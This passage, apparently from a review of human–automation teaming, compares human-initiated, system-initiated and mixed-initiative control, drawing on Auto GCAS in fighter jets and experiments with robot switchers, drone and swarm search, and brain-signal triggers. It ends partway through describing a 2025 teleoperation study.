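The system has saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014, according to Hobbs and Li (2023) in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which also reports that Israel's F-16s will soon get the system. The F-16 total may be out of date, since it hasn't changed in three years. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) adds three F-22s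 to the aircraft saved.

Other services have followed the Air Force. The technology reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026). NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation command, says the rescues also prompted the Marine Corps to seek a similar system for its older Hornets.

These rescues are strong evidence that a machine should sometimes take control without being asked. The Arizona student could not have asked, so the plane would have crashed if the system had waited for a request. But a count of rescues leaves out needless activations and any change in how pilots fly.

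Pilots who trust the system may become complacent, taking more risks near the ground or watching their altitude less closely. The ASASI slides list complacency among the enduring problems of automation, and their answer to whether automation should be the standard remedy for accidents is "Absolutely not!" Complacency would produce more emergencies and make pilots less likely to recover unaided. The system would rescue some of these pilots, so the tally of rescues could rise partly because pilots had become careless.

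The system's late activation discourages pilots from deliberately relying on it, since a pilot who waits for it can expect a violent pull-up close to the ground. It does less to prevent a gradual loss of vigilance. To detect that loss, researchers would need to compare how pilots fly with and without the system, including on the many flights when it never activates.

### When the trigger is wrong about the operator

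Auto GCAS calculates where the aircraft is going and responds in the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or confused. Many proposed systems would instead take over when they detect that the operator is overloaded or about to make a mistake, which is much harder to determine than an aircraft's path.

Inagaki describes several problems with such triggers. Performance measures reveal a problem only after the operator has started to do badly, when help may already be late. Physiological sensors can react to brief fluctuations that don't matter. People also differ in how much they can handle, so a threshold set for an average operator will be wrong for someone with attention to spare and for someone already at their limit. A very sensitive trigger may pass a task back and forth between operator and system with every slight change in the reading.

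Software that infers intentions has a different weakness, because it could flag a sensible but unusual action as a possible error. In one design that Inagaki describes, the computer compares the operator's actions with stored scripts and then with plans that would serve known goals. It treats any action that fits neither as a possible error.

Suppose the drone operator touches nothing for a minute because they are on the phone to the lost walker's sister. The software infers that they are overloaded and starts choosing the sectors itself, just as they are learning where to look. It could also make the opposite error and leave the choice with a confused operator who is busily pressing buttons. Some experiments use brain signals as triggers, but these may show that a person is working hard without showing what they are working on.

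A car's electronics can readily detect whether the driver is braking. In Inagaki and Sheridan's second driving example, however, the computer must infer what the driver is about to do in order to prevent a dangerous lane change. It might base this inference on more frequent glances at the side mirror, and it may well be wrong.

Their model compares two ways of stopping the lane change. Under "hard protection", the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. Under "soft protection", the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by using more force. Hard protection prevents the most accidents in the model, but when the computer is wrong, it also blocks a safe lane change that the driver could complete under soft protection.

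Drivers may object to a takeover even when the computer is right, and better sensors would not remove that objection. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested automatic braking and hard protection against lane changes in a driving simulator in which the computer made no errors. Both prevented accidents that warnings did not. Drivers readily accepted the braking but did not fully accept the lane-change protection. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does something they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

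Unreliable triggers also give the operator more to do. Inagaki notes that if the system might take over wrongly, the operator may have to watch it constantly. Rouse's reasoning then counts against letting the system initiate changes, because an operator too overloaded to ask the system for help is also too overloaded to supervise it.

### Beyond brief emergencies

The case for system initiation is strongest when the takeover is brief, its effects are reversible and everyone agrees on the goal, because an error then does little harm. Auto GCAS comes close to meeting all three conditions. It takes control briefly and then returns it to the pilot, a needless pull-up usually does no more than interrupt the mission, and pilots want to avoid hitting the ground.

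Reversibility matters less when waiting is also irreversible. A pilot near V1, the speed above which a takeoff can no longer be safely aborted, can't undo a decision to stop or to take off, and a delay commits the aircraft to taking off. It may still be better to let a computer decide, but it needs to be right more often than a computer whose mistakes are easy to correct.

A system can also infer what a person wants more safely when they agree on the goal. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. After a ground proximity warning, the pilots immediately tried to climb, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. He finds it hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes at the same time, so the computer could safely have inferred which command was out of date.

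An argument based on unconscious pilots gives little support to software that keeps rearranging the drone operator's work throughout a shift. Rouse proposed in 1977 that a computer should move tasks between people and machines to keep workload near an ideal level. But in ordinary conditions, the operator may be able to judge when to hand over a task almost as well as the computer can. The expected benefit of letting the computer decide is then small, and even a modest disruption could outweigh it.

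A good reason to take control also does not always justify keeping it. The lost radio link was a good reason to let the drone behind the ridge choose its own sector, but that reason disappeared when the link returned. The rule that made the drone finish the sector against the operator's orders needs a separate justification. The argument does not support an automated car handing control to an unprepared driver either, because the driver then faces the same shortage of time that justified automatic action.

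Lack of time doesn't settle whether the system should initiate a change when both acting and failing to act could cause very great harm. Inagaki mentions the Aegis naval combat system, which has a fully automatic defensive mode because operators may not be able to react in time, but a mistaken shot could kill people who posed no threat.

Someone also has to decide how to weigh needless takeovers against the harm that takeovers might prevent. Test pilots helped settle this for Auto GCAS by flying toward the ground until they felt they had to pull up. Inagaki and Sheridan think it is almost impossible to find one alarm threshold that satisfies all drivers, because drivers differ in skill and in how they perceive risk. They propose combining the two kinds of initiation, so that the machine can take control when the driver fails to act and the driver can take it back when the machine is wrong.

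## The case for mixed-initiative and negotiated control

Supporters of mixed-initiative control point out that operators and machines notice different things. In the valley, the operator has learned from the walker's sister that he follows water, which the drones' software cannot detect. A drone can detect that its battery is draining faster than planned long before the operator thinks to check. If only one party is allowed to start a change, the team may act late, or never, on what the other has noticed.

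Mixed initiative also provides a backup when an operator faints or a radio link fails. The experiment in *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) found benefits to each kind of initiation. System-initiated changes made remote driving more efficient and reduced the operator's workload, while human-initiated changes left the operator more aware of the situation.

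The argument that the operator and the system know different things is incomplete, because a drone with a failing battery could report the problem and leave the decision to the operator. To justify letting the drone start the change in autonomy, supporters must add that the operator might not read the report or might be too busy to act on it.

### What counts as mixed initiative

Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term "mixed-initiative" to 1970, when Carbonell used it for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. By the late 1990s, software designers were debating whether programs should do things for their users or give users better tools to do them themselves. Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, offered a way to combine the two.

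James Allen, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, described mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which each party does what it does best. The parties negotiate their roles while they solve the problem, rather than having them assigned beforehand, and whoever knows best how to proceed temporarily coordinates the others. Each party must therefore keep checking whether it should take the lead, given its own abilities, the other demands on it and its partners' abilities. Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, apply the same idea to goals, which can come from either the user or the system.

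Jiang and Arkin object that such definitions allow one-sided systems, in which the human can take control from the robot but the robot can never take it from the human. They count an initiative as mixed only if each member of the team "is authorized to intervene and seize control of it". They apply this test separately to setting a mission's goal, planning the mission and carrying out the plan. If a person sets the goal and makes the plan, and a robot carries it out, both contribute but no initiative is mixed, because they share no phase.

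The F-16's collision avoidance system passes the test for carrying out the plan because it can take the controls from the pilot and the pilot can take them back. It fails for setting goals and planning, which only the pilot does. A drone that is only allowed to propose changes fails for all three, even though it chooses when the operator has to consider a proposal.

### One event under four arrangements

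Suppose fog settles over the sector one drone is searching. Its camera shows almost nothing, and its software calculates that the search would go faster if the drone chose its own sectors until the fog lifts. The operator would rather keep it there because a stream runs through the sector, but is talking to the police by radio and doesn't look at the screen for the first minute.

| Arrangement | What the drone does | What silence means | Who wins a disagreement |
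|---|---|---|---|
| The system suggests and the human consents | Asks to choose its own sectors, and stays until it gets an answer | No | The operator |
| The system acts unless the human vetoes the change in time | Announces that it will start choosing in 20 seconds, then leaves | Yes, once the 20 seconds are up | The operator, within the 20 seconds; after that, the change stands unless the rules let the operator reverse it |
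| Either may seize control at once | Leaves immediately and notifies the operator | The drone doesn't wait for an answer, so the change stands until somebody reverses it | Whoever acted last, until the other acts again |
| The parties exchange proposals until they agree | Proposes the change, and stays while the exchange continues | No agreement yet, so the old allocation continues | Neither; nothing changes without agreement unless the rules provide a fallback |

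During that first minute, the drone either wastes time in the fog or leaves the stream, depending on the arrangement. In every case, the operator doesn't respond because they are on the radio.

Requiring the operator's consent makes sense if an unwanted change would do more harm than a delay. If the delay would be worse, it makes sense to let the system proceed unless the operator vetoes the change. Both rules can fail because an operator who doesn't respond may agree or may not have seen the message. For example, time limits caused trouble in Electric Elves, a project in which software agents managed researchers' meetings.

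Once the operator looks at the screen, negotiation has an advantage. The operator can tell the drone to drop below the fog, follow the stream to the edge of the sector, and then choose its own sectors. This plan combines the camera's evidence with the sister's information, and neither party would have started with it. Under a simple consent or veto rule, the operator can only accept or reject the drone's proposal. If either party may seize control, the operator orders the drone back, and it leaves again because its camera still shows fog.

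### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A machine that is allowed to act or ask needs a way to choose between them. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz developed one for LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft Outlook.

When a user opens a message, LookOut estimates from the text the probability *p* that the user will want to schedule something. Horvitz's team first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it continues to learn by watching the user. It can open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. For each option it works out an expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

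expected utility = *p* × (value if the user wants the service) + (1 − *p*) × (value if the user doesn't)

LookOut then picks the option with the highest result. The same rule can guide the drone in the fog if *p* is the probability that the operator would want it to choose its own sectors. The values below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | Value if the operator wants the change | Value if the operator doesn't |
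|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Asking has a utility of 0.8 in either case. Acting has a higher expected utility only if *p* is above 75%, and doing nothing only if *p* is below 25%. The drone should therefore ask when *p* is between 25% and 75%.

Suppose that interrupting the radio call lowers the value of asking to 0.6. Both thresholds move to 50%, and asking is no longer the best option at any probability. At 60%, the drone now acts without asking, whereas it would have asked an operator with time to spare. In Horvitz's account, an unwanted action is also worse for someone who is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting and partly offsets this effect. Being in a hurry lowers the threshold, because it makes doing nothing worse.

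The earlier condition for a justified takeover compared acting with leaving the human in control, and Horvitz's rule adds the option of asking. But the rule's decisions are only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, and it is often hard to infer what a person wants. Some bad guesses are acceptable in LookOut because an unwanted calendar window does little harm. Users can also set the two thresholds themselves.

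Other features of LookOut make a wrong guess less harmful. If the program can't identify the time of a meeting, it shows the most relevant day, week or month and leaves the rest to the user. A drone that was unsure could similarly make a smaller change, such as moving to a clearer part of its own sector. Horvitz found that users take longer to be ready for help when a message is long, so LookOut waits longer before offering it. If the user doesn't answer a question, LookOut treats the silence as a lack of interest and withdraws. It waits longer before withdrawing if the user is likely to want the service, or if its microphone picks up a "hmm".

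### A switch that the operator and the robot can both use

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested the arrangement in which either the operator or the system can take control immediately. Their wheeled robot had a manual mode, in which the operator steered with a joypad, and an autonomous mode, in which it drove to a destination the operator clicked on. The operator could change modes by pressing a button, and a program called the switcher could change them too.

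The switcher compares the robot's progress with that of an ideal driver:

1. A route planner, the "expert", works from an idealised map without unexpected obstacles or sensor errors. It continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination.
2. The switcher subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, *e*.
3. It smooths the error over time with the formula *E*ₜ = 0.06*e*ₜ + 0.94*E*ₜ₋₁. Each new reading contributes only 6% of the smoothed error *E*, so a brief stop has little effect but a long one adds up.
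4. If the smoothed error is large, at around 0.07 metres per second, the switcher changes the mode. It makes an exception if the robot is reversing, because the driver is probably backing out of a tight spot.
5. An alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen tell the operator about the change.

The researchers set the threshold by replaying recordings from an earlier experiment in which only operators could change modes, and choosing the settings that best predicted when they did. The switcher therefore imitated how people change modes when progress is poor. But people also change modes because they expect trouble or prefer a particular mode, and the switcher can't switch for those reasons.

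The switcher takes control from whichever party is making poor progress, without checking that the other would do better. Chiou and colleagues state that this assumes the operator is willing to give up or accept control when the switcher changes modes, and that the party receiving control can fix the problem.

### Results in simulation and with a real robot

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena measuring 11 by 13.5 metres and back. In one area, artificial noise in the laser scanner made autonomous driving worse. In another, participants had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same three-dimensional object, and the researchers told them to put this ahead of driving. A good team would therefore use manual driving in the noisy area and autonomous driving during the puzzles.

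The second experiment was more realistic. Twelve people drove a real robot through a corridor and offices at the University of Birmingham, looking for hazard signs and for toys that represented living and dead victims. After searching each area, they marked their findings and the robot's path on a paper floor plan. A box that wasn't on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser readings, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

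The results below are averages. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and lower is better.

| Experiment | Who could change modes | Driving time (seconds) | Workload | Mode changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Operator only | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulated robot | Switcher only | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulated robot | Either | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6, including 1.3 by the switcher |
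| Real robot | Nobody (manual driving throughout) | 366.3 | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot | Operator only | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Either | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1, including 3.4 by the switcher |

Mixed initiative gave the fastest driving in simulation. Participants also finished the puzzles faster with mixed initiative, in 34.5 seconds compared with 40 seconds when only they could change modes. They took about as long when they did the puzzles without driving as they did with mixed initiative. One participant said that if they neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful". Collisions did not differ reliably.

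However, the runs in which only the operator could change modes came from an experiment seven months earlier. The same people had already driven the course before they tried mixed initiative, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The comparison between mixed and system-initiated control is fairer because the researchers varied the order of those two conditions. But participants had also practised changing modes in the earlier experiment, and of these two conditions, they could use that skill only under mixed initiative.

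Under mixed initiative, the operators still started about 90% of the changes. Those who had changed modes often in the earlier experiment did so again. The machine intervened only occasionally, which might be all that a team needs if the interventions come at the right moments.

The advantage disappeared with the real robot. Human-initiated control was clearly faster than manual driving, but mixed initiative wasn't reliably faster or slower than either. It averaged about 22 seconds slower than human-initiated control, a difference that could be due to chance with only 12 participants. Practice can't easily explain this result, because the researchers varied the order of all three conditions.

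### Conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues mainly blame what they call "conflict for control", in which the operator and the switcher keep undoing each other's changes. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others struggled to get through the narrowed doorway. The switcher detected little progress towards the destination and changed to autonomous driving. The operator, who hadn't finished, pressed the button to take control back, and the cycle could then repeat. The switcher had to wait a couple of seconds after every change before making another, but the conflicts lasted longer than that.

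Several participants found the switcher intrusive and felt they couldn't drive freely, although many trusted it in general. Others thought it unnecessary because they found it easy to change modes themselves.

The number of mode changes fits this account. Under mixed initiative, the switcher averaged 3.4 changes per run. Operators averaged about 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only they could change modes. Operators may have made the extra changes to take control back, though averages can't show which changes were reversals. Runs in which the switcher made more changes also took longer (correlation 0.68). Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict may have slowed operators down, or that operators who were already driving slowly may have triggered the switcher more often.

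When an operator approached a hazard sign, their destination had changed, but the switcher still measured progress towards the old one. Better measurement of the robot's speed would not have helped. The usual argument for mixed initiative is that the operator has information the machine lacks. That was true here, but the operator could only communicate the information by taking back control.

The F-16 system largely avoids this problem because a pilot almost never wants to hit the ground. A switcher for general driving can't rely on the operator's goal being so constant. Chiou and colleagues recommend that the switcher infer where the operator intends to go, explain its reasons for changing modes, and negotiate instead of overriding the operator. The operator could then refuse to give up control during a manoeuvre, and the switcher could insist on a change in a critical situation.

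### Practice, trust and the sense of control

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019) examined how much of the advantage in the first experiment came from practice. Ten people drove a simulated robot five times under human-initiated control, and ten others did so under mixed initiative. Average times fell from 290.8 to 280.1 seconds in the first group and from 291.5 to 281.6 in the second. The groups did not differ reliably at the start or the end, and the researchers concluded that practice partly explained the earlier advantage. After about an hour and a quarter, both groups were still slower than an expert, who took 272 or 273 seconds, so they probably had more to learn.

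The researchers suggest that a harder task might show more benefit from mixed initiative. The course had only one route, so operators had little reason to choose a new destination and come into conflict with the switcher. The finding of equal performance applies to a task that gave the switcher few chances to help or hinder the operator.

Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, report questionnaire results from the same 20 people. Between the first and fifth runs under mixed initiative, trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, participants' self-confidence rose from 3.75 to 4.5, and their sense that they and the robot understood each other rose from 4.15 to 4.8. The increases under human-initiated control were smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers tested for a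 change within each group but not whether one group changed more than the other, so the study doesn't establish that trust grows faster under mixed initiative.

Under mixed initiative, people who reported a better shared understanding with the robot changed modes less often and finished sooner. That understanding may have made them more efficient, or a run that went well may have made them feel that they understood the robot.

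The questionnaires also measured "locus of control", the extent to which people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. When only the operator could change modes, people who believed this more strongly trusted the robot less. The researchers found no such link under mixed initiative, and suggest that a robot able to take control may seem more like a collaborator than a tool. Each group had only ten people, so this finding is tentative. No participant leaned towards the opposite belief, that luck or other people determine events, so the study doesn't show how such operators would react to a machine that takes control.

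### Finding time to negotiate

Negotiation could prevent many conflicts for control, but it takes time and attention, which are scarce when a change is most needed. The drone's proposal in the fog arrives in the middle of a radio call. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, cite evidence that interruptions increase workload and errors, and that people can take a long time to regain their understanding of the main task. An operator working with a swarm of robots might have several proposals waiting.

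Horvitz's rule helps by suppressing questions that aren't worth the interruption. The operator and the system can also coordinate without asking. Jiang and Arkin contrast explicit coordination, such as questions and warnings, with implicit coordination, in which teammates anticipate each other's needs and adjust. They cite research showing that effective human teams switch between the two under stress. But implicit coordination works only if all teammates have accurate information about the situation and what the others are trying to do. The switcher in Birmingham didn't have that information when operators changed their destination.

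*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a successor to the Birmingham switcher that uses information about the operator's state and intentions, and ranks its reasons for changing modes by how critical they are. Other switchers negotiate each transfer of control or predict where the robot will run into difficulty, and in experiments they have reduced conflicts over it. These results suggest that the conflicts came from the design of the Birmingham switcher and are not inherent in mixed initiative.

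Recent systems allow a fuller exchange between person and machine. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MICoBot, which lets a person and a robot propose, accept or decline requests in ordinary language while they work on a long task together. It is designed for people who differ in how willing they are to help and how well they understand the robot's abilities. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) treats mixed initiative as a planning problem for one person and one machine, and leaves the experimental details to a longer paper. Conversation is easiest to justify in work where a delay of a few seconds does little harm, and would not help a pilot who has two seconds to react.

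Hussein and Abbass suggest that the system should start changes in autonomy when there is a hard time limit, and the human should start them otherwise. In the valley, the drone could discuss the fog with the operator but turn away from a cliff without asking. This saves time in an emergency, but either the operator or the system has to determine that there is one. If the system does, a false alarm gives it control without negotiation.

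## Experiments that compare human, system and shared initiation

Few experiments have varied who may start a change in autonomy while keeping the task the same, although supporters of each arrangement expect it to make teams work better. In the robot-driving experiments by Chiou and colleagues, mixed initiative did best in simulation but not with a real robot. Other researchers' results also conflict, partly because their set-ups differed in ways that have little to do with who starts a change.

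### Two hundred robots and one supervisor

Hardin and Goodrich had each participant supervise 200 simulated robots searching a wilderness for five missing people. Ten items from each missing person's backpack were scattered around that person, and the map also contained hundreds of irrelevant objects. The robots sent everything they found to a queue, where the participant kept or rejected each item. Each participant did a training mission and then four searches of up to ten minutes.

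The robots had three levels of autonomy. At the high level, they chose their own search areas and swept them 30 metres apart. At the medium level, they searched closely around a backpack item, 6 metres apart, until they found its owner. At the low level, they swept an area the supervisor assigned and then waited for orders.

The three conditions gave the supervisor different powers:

- Under system initiation, the supervisor only sorted items. The robots started at the high level and switched to the medium level when the supervisor identified a backpack item.
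- Under human initiation, the supervisor drew search areas, assigned robots to them and made every change of level.
- Under mixed initiative, the supervisor could still direct robots to an area, but they chose their next area themselves when they finished. Either the supervisor or the identification of a backpack item could start a close search.

In the first experiment, 12 people searched maps with either 200 or 400 irrelevant objects. The three arrangements did not differ reliably in how many missing people the teams found. With 400 objects, supervisors took much longer to sort each item, but the searches were about as successful as with 200, because enough robots were working to advance the search while items waited in the queue.

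For the second experiment, with 18 people, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the robots down and halved their chance of noticing an object. In a close search, the chance of noticing an object in a robot's path fell from 90% to 45%. If each pass is independent, it takes four passes to get back above 90%, so sending many robots to the right place mattered more. They acknowledge that the new settings were less realistic and made human input more important. Clear differences in the main results appeared only after these changes.

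| Result of the second experiment | System initiation | Human initiation | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated chance of success | Lowest | Second | Highest, about 57% |
| Missing people found | Fewest | Joint first | Joint first |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time robots spent idle | None | 18% | None |
| Time to sort an item, in simulator time steps | 163 | 923 | 550 |

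Hardin and Goodrich conclude that mixed initiative was best overall because it ranked first on more measures than either alternative. But it only tied with human initiation on missing people found, and came second to it on backpack items found. Mixed initiative led on the calculated chance of success, which combines the assumed probability that a person is in a given place with the probability that robots passing through would notice them. The reported test of that measure compares all three arrangements at once, so system initiation's poor result may account for much of the difference.

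The robots covered the most ground under system initiation, but this helped little because 88% of the items on the map were irrelevant to the search. Under mixed initiative, they travelled just as far but returned repeatedly to promising areas.

The system-only condition was also a weak version of system initiation, because the supervisor couldn't direct the search. Some participants had maps shaded to show where the missing people were likely to be, but in this condition they couldn't pass that information on to the robots. A system could start every change in autonomy and still let a person tell it where to look. The result is therefore evidence against robots that can't use the supervisor's knowledge, and weaker evidence about who should start changes in autonomy.

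Even when supervisors could direct the robots, the maps made little difference to most results. Hardin and Goodrich observed that supervisors often sent distant robots when others were closer, so poor assignments may have cancelled out the benefit of knowing where to search.

The clearest drawback of human initiation in this experiment was that 18% of the robots, or 36 of 200, were idle on average. Some supervisors were too busy to give new orders, some didn't notice that robots had finished, and some had trouble finding the idle ones on the screen. Mixed initiative avoided this because robots that finished an area chose another.

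But a supervisor could get the same benefit under human initiation by telling the robots in advance to choose a new area whenever they finished one. The menu already offered something close to this, a high level at which robots kept choosing new areas. The advantage of mixed initiative may therefore have come partly from a better default that a busy supervisor didn't have to remember to select.

Supervisors sorted items fastest under system initiation because they had nothing else to do. It is more informative to compare mixed initiative (550 time steps) with human initiation (923), because supervisors in both conditions also managed robots. Managing the robots took less effort under mixed initiative, which left more time for sorting. In the first experiment, though, sorting took longer under mixed initiative than under human initiation when there were 400 irrelevant objects (2,059 time steps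 against 1,726). The researchers found no reliable sign that the effect of workload depended on who initiated changes, so this reversal could be due to chance.

### A brain signal and a button

Bailey and colleagues compared a trigger based on brain activity with a button the operator could press. They ran two experiments, each with 40 students, and analysed the results of 36 students from each. Participants did several jobs at once on a simulated flight display. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for faults that an automatic system had missed. They also tried to remember readings from other instruments for a test after each of the three 15-minute trials.

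Only the joystick task could switch between manual and automatic control. In the first experiment, software switched it for half the students based on their brain signals, to keep their engagement steady. In the second, half the students could press the space bar to get ten seconds of automation.

For each of the remaining students, the joystick task switched between manual and automatic at the same moments as another student's, and they could not influence the switching. This design, which psychologists call a yoked control, separates the effect of starting the changes from the effect of the automation itself.

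| What started the changes | Workload (lower is better) | Fuel-level error (lower is better) | Instrument readings recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own brain signals | 58.6 | 159.8 | 68% |
| A copy of another student's brain-based schedule | 63.3 | 146.3 | 61% |
| The student, by pressing a button | 73.5 | 182.8 | 64% |
| A copy of another student's button presses | 60.5 | 127.7 | 71% |

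Students with the brain-based system reported much less workload (58.6) than students with the button (73.5). This difference was reliable, but the two systems did not differ reliably on any of the tasks or in recall. The lower workload supports system initiation, but the two groups took part in separate experiments, so other differences between the students or sessions may have contributed.

The comparison within the second experiment is stronger evidence that choosing when to automate takes effort, and more direct than what Thropp and colleagues found, because both groups of students had the same amount of automation at the same times. Students with the button reported more workload and controlled the fuel levels less accurately than students who received the same ten-second bursts without choosing them. Bailey and colleagues reason that judging their own performance and deciding when to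 get help gave the students with the button an extra task.

Students who pressed the button more often also did worse on the joystick task and reported a higher workload. Bailey and colleagues suggest that frequent switching distracted them. Alternatively, students who were already struggling may have pressed the button more often.

The copied schedules also give reason to doubt that the brain signals caused the low workload in the first experiment. Students whose automation followed someone else's brain signals did the tasks about as well as students whose automation followed their own, and did not report reliably more workload. Not having to decide when to switch the automation may have reduced workload more than getting help at the right moment did.

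Brain-based timing did seem to help students whom a questionnaire identified as more likely to be complacent about automation. On a copied schedule, they remembered fewer instrument readings than less complacent students did. When students' own brain signals controlled the automation, the two groups remembered about the same number.

The button was also an awkward form of human initiation, because the student started each change to automatic control but the system started each change back. After ten seconds, a timer returned the joystick task to the student, whether or not they were ready. A driver who had to switch cruise control back on every ten seconds might well decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

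Most students had the joystick task on automatic for only about 7% of the experiment, although some used automation for as much as 40% of it. Bailey and colleagues had set the automatic period at ten seconds because that was the average length in the first experiment. They acknowledge that a longer period, or one that the student could choose, might have worked better. The experiment shows that this button was burdensome to use, but a switch that stayed where the operator left it might not be.

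### Two triggers and a noisy control room

Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) compared human initiation with two kinds of system initiation. Their 36 participants operated a simulated, highly automated industrial process. One group controlled the level of automation themselves. The system changed the level for the other two groups, in response to events for one and to the operator's performance for the other. Participants trained for three hours and then worked a four-hour session, partly in quiet and partly in loud noise meant to cause stress.

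None of the three arrangements clearly outperformed the others. Participants who controlled the automation themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. The experiment does not show that this confidence made them better operators, though a more active approach might help in situations the session didn't include.

Participants in one of the two system-initiated groups, where the system responded to their performance, reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than participants under either of the other arrangements. *Teaming with Technology*, which discusses this experiment in a review of the field, suggests that operators may worry that the system will take over when they perform poorly. A change triggered by an event such as an equipment fault does not imply that the operator has performed poorly.

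The workload results would have favoured human initiation if the researchers had tested only the performance trigger, and would have shown little difference if they had tested only the event trigger. It is therefore risky to generalise about system initiation from an experiment that tests a single trigger.

The experiment also suggests that starting changes is not always a burden. Participants who controlled the automation did not report the extra workload that Bailey's students did. They had trained for three hours, whereas Bailey's students had practised for 20 minutes and could get help on only one task, in ten-second bursts.

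In another experiment with a simulated process of this kind, the operator always made the choice, but what led to it varied. Some of the 60 participants could change the automation whenever they liked, some received a prompt, and some had to choose when the system told them to. All three methods helped participants cope with noise. Prompts can help an operator who would choose well but doesn't notice that a choice is needed.

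### A robot that changes its own level of autonomy

Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024) tested system initiation in a computer game about office work (*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*). The player and a simulated robot filed documents, shelved books and threw away rubbish. A counter separated them, and each depended on the other. For example, only the player could pick up documents, and only the robot could pick up their labels. A doorbell announced deliveries, which the team missed if neither answered in time.

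Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played three rounds of eight minutes each. In four groups, the robot's level of autonomy never changed. Depending on the group, the robot took commands and otherwise kept to its current task, asked the player what to do, suggested an action and waited for approval, or usually acted first and then informed the player.

In the fifth group, the robot moved among these levels according to rules. When the player needed a label, for instance, the robot estimated which colour they needed. It asked if it was unsure, proposed a colour if it was fairly confident, and fetched the label without asking if it was very confident. When a delivery arrived, the robot answered the door if the player hadn't noticed or was too far away. If the player was closer, it asked them to go.

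| Robot's level of autonomy | Average team score | Average commands from the player |
|---|---|---|
| None: takes commands | 206 | 30 |
| Low: asks what to do | 197 | 31 |
| Moderate: suggests and waits | 203 | 19 |
| High: acts and informs | 211 | 16 |
| Changes by itself | 220 | 17.5 |

The robot that changed its own level of autonomy had the highest average score, and according to the paper's abstract, team performance was best with it. But none of the differences in score was statistically significant, and this robot's lead over the one with fixed high autonomy was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores varied).

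Some of the other differences were reliable. Teams accepted more deliveries with the self-adjusting robot than with the three less autonomous ones, and players gave it fewer commands than they gave the two least autonomous robots. But the robot with fixed high autonomy also had these advantages, so they may have come from the robot taking the initiative in its work, whether or not it could also change its own autonomy.

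More importantly, none of the players could change the robot's autonomy level themselves. The experiment compares system-initiated changes with no changes, so it cannot show whether the system or the player should initiate them. Players could still command individual actions at any time. The robot might suggest an alternative, but it obeyed if they insisted.

The experiment also shows that a machine's questions can easily go unanswered. Players responded to only 27% of the messages in which the low-autonomy robot asked what to do. Some were concentrating on their own work and missed the messages, which appeared only as text and buttons on the screen. Some were reluctant to answer because they had to move from the keyboard to the mouse. It would therefore have been a mistake to treat many of these players' silence as consent, but a robot required to wait for an answer would often not have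 received one.

Players sometimes compensated for the robot's mistakes, which may have hidden differences between the groups. If the robot brought a label of the wrong colour, for example, a player could work on a document that matched it. Salikutluk and colleagues think the game was too easy to reveal large effects, since players could score well by commanding the robot almost all the time. Changing the level of autonomy at the right moment might matter more in a task where mistakes are harder to repair.

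### A direct comparison from 2025

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* directly compared human initiation with system initiation. Participants guided a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. The robot had two levels of autonomy. At the lower level, the participant drove it remotely, and at the higher level, the participant monitored it while it drove itself. Either the participant or the robot controlled switching between the levels.

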